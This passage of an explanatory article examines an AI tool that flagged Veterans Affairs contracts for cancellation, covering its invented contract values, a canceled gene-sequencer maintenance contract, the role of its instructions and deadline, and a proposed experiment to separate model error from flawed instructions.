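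The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only around $35,000. ProPublica found at least two dozen marked contracts that the department had since canceled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in research on cancer treatments.

The VA replied that its staff had reviewed every decision several times. Reviewers do seem to have rejected most of the tool's suggestions. The department had canceled only about 600 contracts in total, including any that the tool never marked, so at least 70% of the marked contracts were still in place. Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes were certainly made and that nobody should simply act on the code's output. It is unknown how many of the canceled contracts would have been kept without the tool.

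No one seems to have published a count of the maintenance contracts the tool marked, so one canceled contract isn't enough to show that it was biased against maintenance in general. Its instructions protected some maintenance work, including safety audits of medical equipment. Hospitals need both inspections and repairs, but the instructions protected inspections more clearly.

### The model, the instructions and the aim

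The invented contract values resulted mainly from the model used and the short extracts it received. A current model that could read whole contracts and look up payment records would probably get nearly all the values right.

A more capable model might still mark the gene sequencer, because maintenance is almost always at least one layer removed from the patient, however much the patient depends on it. Suppose the VA has two maintenance contracts, one for a device that doctors use every day and one for a device in storage. A rule based on distance from the patient treats them the same. The transformer example shows the same sign of neglect. A more capable model would apply the rule more accurately unless it questioned the rule itself.

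Such a rule was attractive because officials wanted savings within 30 days, and sorting contracts by type is much quicker than finding out what would happen if each one ended. An engineer given the same deadline and instructions might also have marked the gene sequencer contract. If the aim had been, for example, to find contracts that the department could end without harming patients or research, the model would have had to consider the consequences of each cancellation.

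Lavingia published the code, so researchers could separate these causes. They could give a current model the full contracts and the original instructions, then run it again, asking it to estimate what would fail, how soon and at what cost. If the first run still marked the gene sequencer contract and the second kept it, the original instructions would be the main cause of the error.
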